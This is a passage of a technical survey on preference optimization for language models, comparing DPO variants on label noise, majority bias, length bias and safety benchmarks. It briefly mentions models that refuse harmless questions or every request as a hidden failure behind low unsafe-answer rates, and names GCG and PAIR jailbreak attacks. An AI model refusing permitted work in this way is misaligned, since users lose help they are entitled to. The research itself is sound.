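Lin and Brown tested both predictions on reward models for simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one task, the majority wanted an agent to stand still and a minority wanted it to move fast, while all users wanted it to avoid certain regions. In the other, the majority wanted a simulated runner to go forwards rather than backwards, within a speed limit. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. In both tasks, the reward models scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but gave too much reward to whatever the majority wanted. They report that performance on new tasks dropped sharply when they added the learned reward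 to the new task's own reward. They propose learning a range of behaviours from the preferences and training a controller to combine them, which was more robust to the imbalance. Their paper also includes a preliminary task in the style of a language model, but they did not use it in the ten-to-one reward tests.

DPO can amplify a majority's preference far beyond its share of the data. Suppose ten users always prefer a bulleted answer, one always prefers prose, and each contributes the same number of comparisons between two such answers. The Bradley–Terry reward gap that fits these labels is $\log 10$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the bulleted answer by $10^{10}$. The user who prefers prose would therefore almost never see it, despite supplying 9% of the comparisons.

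### Counts of topics and annotators

Detecting a dominant group requires a record of who supplied each comparison. The dataset descriptions in Afzali and colleagues' paper give sizes and sources, but not how many annotators there were or how many comparisons each supplied.

| Dataset | Published count | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, after removing long examples | 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness training pairs | Crowdworkers |
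| UltraFeedback, binarized | 61,100 training pairs | GPT-4 scores |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums | Votes on comments |

This version of HH-RLHF is split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a few prolific crowdworkers could still have supplied most of the labels. In UltraFeedback, a single model provides every score, so no other rater offsets any bias in its scoring. SHP treats a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another and still received more votes. Its labels therefore reflect the preferences of whoever votes on each forum, and the dataset's description does not include the number of preferences from each forum.

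Some datasets have topic counts, including the four that Djuhera and colleagues sorted by task. These counts help a developer find rare topics, but under the projection theorem, the effect of an imbalance also depends on which preferences the model cannot fit at the same time. A small topic may distort the model if its preferences conflict with the rest, even though a more common topic whose preferences agree with the rest may cause no trouble.

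### Many prompts with two responses each

Preference datasets often have tens of thousands of prompts but only two responses to each. Wang, Tong and colleagues see this as an imbalance between breadth (the number of prompts) and depth (the number of responses per prompt). To correct it, they keep a fraction $s$ of the prompts and raise the number of responses per prompt from 2 to $2/s$. With $s = 0.1$, a dataset of 50,000 prompts with two responses each becomes 5,000 prompts with 20 each.

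The method groups prompts by similarity and keeps the most typical tenth of each group. A fine-tuned model writes new responses, GPT-4 scores them, and the method forms pairs from the scores. The full method, Balanced Preference Optimization, then groups these pairs by the gradients they produce and keeps those closest to the centre of each group. Some prompts end up with more pairs than others. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on the safety dataset and on helpfulness data from HH-RLHF.

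| Training data | Safety pairs | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF pairs | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, original pairs | 50,489 | 36.84% | 27,000 | 18.14% |
| A tenth of the prompts, original pairs | 5,094 | 45.75% | 2,744 | 20.12% |
| A tenth of the prompts, many new pairs | 45,522 | 46.18% | 32,928 | 25.34% |
| Balanced Preference Optimization | 4,570 | 48.24% | 3,312 | 40.25% |

On the safety dataset, most of the gain came from discarding prompts. Adding responses to the remaining prompts then raised the win rate by only 0.43 points. This suggests that many of the original prompts were redundant or unhelpful, not that the remaining ones needed more responses. Extra responses helped more on HH-RLHF, but the version with many new pairs scored 4.42 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.71 for ordinary DPO.

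The new responses also came from a different source than the old ones, the fine-tuned version of the model being trained, and GPT-4 had scored them, so they may have helped for reasons other than their number per prompt. RS-DPO, a rival method that also generates new responses but doesn't discard any prompts, reached 47.48% on the safety data and 33.31% on HH-RLHF, both higher than the simple remedy's scores. A fair test of depth would generate the same number of new pairs in two conditions, spreading them over many prompts in one and few in the other.

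The method also doesn't balance topics, because it keeps the same fraction of every group of similar prompts. A topic that dominates the original dataset still dominates the smaller one. Choosing the most typical prompts may remove unusual requests within each topic.

### Longer chosen responses

Chosen responses may also be systematically longer than rejected ones. Length affects DPO partly because its implicit reward sums a log-ratio over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training makes every token in both 1% more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards rise by 0.30 and 0.10, so the margin widens by 0.20 from length alone. SimPO averages over tokens, so the same change would leave its margin unchanged.

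A model can also learn from the labels to prefer longer responses. If the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response gets 70% of the labels right. A model that could represent only length would fit these labels best with a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds of the longer response by nearly 5,000. This is an extreme case, but a small, consistent difference can have a large effect in practice, as in the earlier experiment with section headings.

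Length may simply correlate with a quality that people want, such as completeness. A model that can represent completeness does not need to rely on length, provided the dataset includes enough pairs in which the shorter answer is the more complete one. Developers could also reweight the pairs so that those with longer and shorter chosen responses count equally. This reduces the reward gap to zero in the length-only case, but it also removes any genuine preference for longer answers. Afzali and colleagues point to a version of DPO by Park and colleagues (2024) that tries to separate length from quality within the loss.

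### Imbalance within a pair

A model may find one response in a pair more predictable from the prompt than the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this with an estimate of mutual information:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y \mid x)$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token given the prompt, averaged over the response. $H(y)$ is the same average without the prompt. If the prompt lowers the average uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.4, the mutual information is 0.6. The imbalance of a pair is the difference in mutual information between its two responses.

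Zhao and colleagues call this quantity a measure of comprehension, but it only records the model's certainty, which can be high even when the predicted words are wrong.

One study measured mutual information on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe requests and half with unsafe ones. On unsafe requests, where the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is not, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B tended to have higher mutual information with the chosen response. On safe requests, they tended to have higher mutual information with the rejected response.

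To test whether the gap matters, Zhao and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap, kept the same ratio of safe to unsafe requests in both halves, and ran ordinary DPO on each. The large-gap half produced larger margins during training but less safe models. The Mistral model trained on the small-gap half scored 1.28 points higher (about four prompts) on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher (about eight prompts) on the unsafe part of XsTest. Qwen showed a similar pattern on the safety tests and little difference on general ones.

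Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap causes overfitting, but their experiment shows only an association, because they sorted existing pairs instead of changing the gap within a pair. Large-gap pairs might also differ more in length, style or severity, and any of these could make them easy to separate without teaching the model much about safety. Rewriting one response to change the gap while preserving its meaning and length would be a better test of the cause. Showing overfitting would also require comparing margins on training pairs with margins on similar held-out pairs, because a larger training margin alone doesn't prove it.

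### Balanced DPO

Zhao and colleagues turn the measure into a training method, B-DPO. It multiplies the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses by

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The response with higher mutual information gets the smaller weight, and $\alpha = 1.5$ sets the strength of the correction. If the mutual information is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A scaling factor then restores the overall weight that ordinary DPO would give the pair, so the correction changes only the balance between raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

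The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GCG and PAIR are automated attacks that alter a request to get past a model's safety training.

| Test | Qwen2-7B, DPO | Qwen2-7B, B-DPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, B-DPO | Vicuna-7B, DPO | Vicuna-7B, B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 84.03 | 92.01 | 70.29 | 73.48 | 78.85 | 85.62 |
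| XsTest, unsafe part | 81.50 | 84.50 | 79.00 | 82.50 | 82.00 | 87.50 |
| GCG | 93.54 | 98.59 | 65.25 | 81.82 | 90.51 | 90.91 |
| PAIR | 76.00 | 80.00 | 72.00 | 80.00 | 56.00 | 58.00 |

B-DPO scored higher than DPO in all twelve comparisons, and the average over four general benchmarks hardly changed for any model. Some of the gains are small. The PAIR test has only 50 requests, so a two-point gain there is a difference of one request. The improvement on GCG for Mistral stands out because ordinary DPO had reduced that score from 76.97 to 65.25. Computing the mutual information raised the total running time on Qwen from 1.5 to 1.9 hours.

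An ablation on Qwen makes the source of the gain less clear, because most of it came from combining the weights with the scaling factor. On StrongReject, the weights alone raised DPO's score from 84.03 to 85.30, the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.58, and the two together raised it to 92.01. Zhao and colleagues attribute the combined effect to more stable gradients.

B-DPO may also succeed simply because, on unsafe requests, it usually pushes down the harmful response more strongly than it raises the safe one, nearly three times as strongly in the example above. It does this because the chosen response to an unsafe request usually has the higher mutual information. In the DPO-Shift experiments, even slightly strengthening the push against rejected responses made one model's text unreadable. B-DPO may avoid this because on safe requests, which made up half of its data, it tends to raise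 the chosen response more strongly than it pushes down the rejected one. A control with one fixed pair of weights for all unsafe requests and another for all safe ones would show whether measuring each pair improves the results.

Penalizing harmful answers more strongly could also make a model refuse harmless questions. To detect this, XsTest includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts.

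## Robustness to wrong labels, conflicting annotators and unfamiliar prompts

A robust model should still improve when some labels are wrong, behave sensibly when annotators disagree, and apply what it learned to prompts unlike those in the data. A wrong label makes training lower the probability of the better response. When annotators disagree, one rejects the response that another chooses. On unfamiliar prompts, the question is whether training against rejected responses teaches a model anything that imitating the chosen ones would not.

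### Flipped labels

Suppose a labeller compares a correct drug dose with a dangerous one and picks the dangerous one by mistake. The correct dose becomes the rejected response, and DPO lowers its probability while raising that of the dangerous dose. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would also teach the dangerous dose, but its loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of the correct one.

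Random flips weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as each comparison has many labels. If annotators prefer the better response 95% of the time and random errors then flip 30% of their labels, 68% of the labels still favour that response. The best-fitting margin falls from 2.94 to 0.75. But most pairs in public datasets have only one label, so if it is flipped, there are no correct labels to outweigh it.

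DPO also gives flipped pairs more weight as the model improves. Suppose the model has learned to favour correct doses, so that correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 3 and flipped pairs have a margin of −3. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives a correct pair a weight of 0.005 and a flipped pair a weight of 0.095, about twenty times as much. If one label in twenty is wrong, the flipped pairs have about as much total weight as the correct ones.

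*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration in Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO for three epochs. The 30% of pairs with the largest gradients supplied a growing share of each batch's update, while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or declined. Some of these pairs may have correct labels, because difficult pairs with correct labels also produce large gradients.

### How KTO treats examples the model gets badly wrong

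Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update on an example shrinks to zero as its implicit reward goes to plus or minus infinity. At equal distances from the reference point, a wrong label therefore has the same weight as a correct one, so if one label in twenty is wrong, the correct labels together have 19 times the weight of the wrong ones.

This helps only after the model has learned enough to contradict the wrong labels. At the start of training, every example is close to the reference point, so wrong labels have their full effect. KTO may also neglect hard examples with correct labels, such as the right answer to a question that the model confidently gets wrong.

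Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs to reduce this underfitting. A lower $\beta$ helps because the distance from the reference point is proportional to it. When the log-ratio is 30 below the reference point, the distance is −3 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the push divided by $\beta$ is 18% of its starting value. At $\beta = 0.01$, the distance is −0.3 and the percentage is 98%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO when preference data have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. They also suggest that KTO does so well on public datasets because the data are noisy, but the proof about gradients does not establish that.

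### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. For a pair with margin $m$, their noise-corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

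Robust DPO takes the DPO loss on each preference pair as labelled and subtracts a fraction of the loss on the same pair with its labels swapped. The swapped losses cancel when averaged over random label flips, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on the true labels.

An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it and does not divide by $1-2\varepsilon$. Its loss is lowest at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 0.85 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so it discourages very high confidence in any label. The table shows the weight on each gradient at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The KTO values are for a desirable example with a weight of 1, and for them the columns refer to that single response's distance from the reference point.

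| Loss | At −3 | At 0 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| KTO | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| cDPO | 0.065 | 0.020 | −0.025 |
| rDPO | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.080 |

With rDPO, a pair the model misorders has only about twice the weight of one it orders correctly. But the weight never falls to zero, and on a pair with a single label, the loss decreases without limit as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. The correction is exact on average, but it cannot identify which pairs have flipped labels.

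Noise also increases the amount of data needed. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping the bound at its noise-free level takes about six times as many pairs at a flip rate of 30%, and a hundred times as many at 45%.

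Developers rarely know the flip rate, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. A single rate also poorly describes concentrated errors, such as those in the earlier poisoning test, where every added harmlessness pair had the wrong label.

### Tests with controlled flip rates

In experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO withstood added label flips better than DPO and cDPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) later found a more mixed result in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF and used a larger reward model in place of human preferences, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 for cDPO and rDPO throughout. The table averages each model's win rates against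 a baseline model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 |
| cDPO | 54.67 | 42.29 | 37.53 |
| rDPO | 58.30 | 55.01 | 37.05 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 |

rDPO beat DPO by nearly six points when $\varepsilon$ matched the rate of added flips, but lost by five when no flips were added. The loss may have occurred because rDPO overcorrects when $\varepsilon$ is too high. At a 45% flip rate, the labels carried so little information that none of the offline methods did well, and DPO beat the baseline model in only 52% of comparisons.

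Drawing new responses did not protect the model from wrong labels. Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model on the dataset's labels and uses it to pick the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. With clean labels, three rounds of this gave the best result in the table. With 45% of the labels flipped, performance worsened in every round because the preference model's errors became the labels for the next round.

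Other methods try to limit the influence of suspicious pairs. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO tolerates poor individual responses better than flipped pairs, and proposes Dr. DPO, which adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts. Liu and colleagues' CompassDPO waits until 30% of training is complete, then looks for pairs with strongly negative margins. It mixes the loss on a few of them with the loss for the opposite label:

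$$(1-w)\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + w\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

CompassDPO keeps the average $w$ in each batch within a fixed budget and softly caps the largest losses instead of discarding the pairs that produce them. Liu and colleagues report that its advantage over other versions of DPO was clearest when they deliberately flipped labels.

CompassDPO reduces the influence of the pairs that SAGE, the selection method described earlier, prioritizes. SAGE can prioritize them safely because a program checks its labels.

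### Softer labels from a preference model

The best offline results in the flip test came from DP3O, the method that Zhang, Zhou and Cai propose. It trains a preference model on the original pairs and uses its predictions to soften their labels, a process called preference distillation. If the preference model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of being better, DP3O trains towards

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$$

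$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\log\sigma(m) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, whose loss always falls as the margin grows. With a smaller $\alpha$, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of $\log(q/(1-q))$, and the gradient pulls the margin back if it grows beyond that. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the preference model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance of being better, which suggests a flipped label. Then $q$ is 0.6 and the target margin is 0.41. At $\alpha = 0$, the target is −1.39, so training would favor the rejected response.

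A preference model trained on the same noisy labels may make better judgements because it is less prone to memorizing the wrong ones. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested whether each kind of model could memorize randomly flipped labels. A DPO-style model memorized them completely, while a preference model of the same size stayed at chance. They attribute this to the preference model's simpler output, a single score for each response, whereas DPO's implicit reward sums log-ratios over all the response's tokens.

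Soft labels reduce random variation in the loss but add the preference model's errors, so the benefit depends on that model's accuracy. DP3O performed worse when the preference model was replaced with a DPO-style one. Training the preference model also increased the total time from 0.92 to 1.55 hours. In a larger experiment on UltraFeedback without added label flips, DP3O achieved length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of 17.6% with Mistral-7B and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO.

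### When the annotators disagree

Contradictory labels are not always mistakes. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefers response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO's optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

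The model can therefore still produce the minority's answer, B, more often than A if B was sufficiently more likely than A under the reference model. The optimal KTO model always produces A, as long as desirable and undesirable examples have equal weights.

This result applies only if the reference model favours B strongly enough, and the threshold depends on $\beta$. With a 60/40 split, the threshold is 1.5 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. A ratio of 58 is a strong bias when the answers are "yes" and "no", but one long text can easily be that much more likely than another, since over 150 tokens the ratio amounts to an average difference of 2.7% per token. However, users notice the combined probability of all the texts that give the same answer, which the theorem does not describe.

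The DPO result is also not clearly a fault. A KL-penalized objective is meant to balance the annotators' preferences against the reference model, and a 60/40 split is weak evidence for moving far from that model. The minority's answer wins because the reference model already favoured it, not because DPO gives the minority's labels extra weight. A developer who wants to give the majority's preference more weight can lower $\beta$.

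At KTO's optimum, the model always gives the majority's preferred answer, regardless of the reference model and whether the split is 51/49 or 99/1. In practice, KTO's updates become very small before the model reaches this point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the majority's answer conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that it could make people's preferences more alike if many people used such models. At low $\beta$, DPO doesn't preserve the split either, as the earlier example of bulleted answers showed.

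Noise correction can make this worse for a minority. If all the labels in a 60/40 split are sincere but a developer sets rDPO's flip rate to 30%, the corrected loss treats the split as 75/25. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor favouring A rises from about 58 to about 59,000. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether an annotator made a mistake or had a different preference.

### Conflicts between rating criteria

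One response in a pair can also be better by one criterion and worse by another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found that nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback contain such conflicts. They studied datasets in which each pair has a label for just one criterion, and trained a small reward model for each criterion to estimate the missing labels.

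If $\Delta r_j$ is the chosen response's estimated advantage on criterion $j$, the preference divergence of a pair labelled on criterion $k$ is

$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{j \ne k} \Delta r_j$$

A negative value means that the other criteria broadly agree with the label. For example, estimated advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 give a value of −0.6, while −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 give 0.8. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values and trains on them with ordinary DPO. It also corrects the reward models for their tendency to favour longer answers.

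The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on versions of UltraFeedback with fewer or more conflicts. The starting model scored 14.00.

| Training data | 10% conflict level | 30% conflict level |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.14 | 16.44 |
| Random 30% | 19.56 | 18.82 |
| 30% with the most negative divergence | 26.11 | 24.71 |

More conflict lowered the full-data model's score by 4.7 points and the selected-data model's by only 1.4. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than it was before DPO, which is good evidence that lowering the probability of those rejected responses does harm. Relabelling every pair by its average rating across the criteria also helped, scoring 22.21 without discarding any data, but it requires ratings on all the criteria.

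Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume that a single overall preference exists and treat conflicts mainly as data quality problems. If the same rule were applied to annotators instead of criteria, it would discard pairs on which one annotator disagreed with all the others. It could raise average scores by removing minority preferences from the data.

### Supervised and preference training on unfamiliar prompts

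Training only on chosen responses avoids directly lowering the probability of good answers, but it also loses the information in the comparison with rejected ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared preference training with conditional supervised fine-tuning, which uses both kinds of response without directly lowering the probability of either. This method marks each response as "good" or "bad" during training, then asks for a good one during use. DPO did at least as well at every model size, but the advantage of the stronger losses was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The test prompts came from the same kinds of data as the training prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

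Liu and colleagues' safety experiments are more informative. They trained models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four other safety benchmarks. Two judge models measured how often each trained model gave an unsafe answer. The table averages the eight resulting percentages with equal weight, so its figures differ slightly from the paper's averages.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
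|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 23.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.1 | 62.5 |
| cDPO | 31.7 | 21.0 |
| DPO | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| rDPO | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| CompassDPO | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models less safe, while every preference method made them safer. If the supervised training imitated this dataset's chosen responses, that could explain the decline, because each chosen response is only the safer of two and may still be unsafe. DPO can still learn from the difference between the two responses. This explanation would not apply to a dataset whose chosen responses were all safe.

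The ranking of the losses is also consistent with a more persistent push against harmful responses being helpful. cDPO stops widening the margin early, DPO's push fades gradually and rDPO's never fades. rDPO's good result without deliberately flipped labels may therefore have little to do with correcting noise. A model that refused every request would also score zero, so low rates alone do not show that a model is still useful. The judges also disagreed at times. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, DPO cut Llama's rate from 87.5% to 41.0% according to one judge, but raised it from 23.5% to 28.5% according to the other.

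The earlier refusal experiment showed that safety gains are not guaranteed even on familiar kinds of prompt. On general benchmarks, the effect of preference training varies by task. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's larger comparison, DPO on UltraFeedback raised TruthfulQA scores by 12.7 points for Mistral-7B and 8.2 for Llama-3-8B over their supervised starting models, but lowered GSM8K scores by 6.4 and 7.7 points, respectively. DP3O also lowered GSM8K scores, but by less. The starting models were trained on a different dataset, so these results measure the effect of adding preference training but don't compare it with imitating UltraFeedback's chosen responses. The endpoint-probing results described earlier suggest only that lowering the probability of rejected responses helps shape the answers to unfamiliar prompts late in training.

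### Near-certain preferences

A model may also have to infer a preference between responses that the data never compare directly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that such inferences become fragile when the known preferences are close to certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for three responses A, B and C multiply:

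$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} \cdot \frac{p_{CB}}{1-p_{CB}}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. Suppose C beats B only 2% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the model predicts that A and B are about equally good. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, it predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. A change of two percentage points in one preference has moved another by almost fifty.

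They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of the samples. They varied how often the second beat the third, from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and included no comparisons between the first and third. After DPO, small changes in the data sometimes switched the model's preference almost completely.

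Some of these switches did not occur where the theory predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. Another possible cause is that DPO amplifies small changes in the labels, even when no preferences are near-certain. At $\beta = 0.1$ with a neutral reference model, raising the share of labels that favor a response from 45% to 55% moves the optimum from 12% to 88%.

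The problem matters for ordinary datasets because a pair with only one label looks like a unanimous preference. DPO's objective places no limit on the margin for such a pair, but DP3O's softer targets do. Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between preserving strong preferences and keeping predictions elsewhere stable. They would accept the instability in a narrow model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour, but would weaken the preferences in a general-purpose model. Rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs in their analysis, but cost more to collect. The analysis does not cover circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
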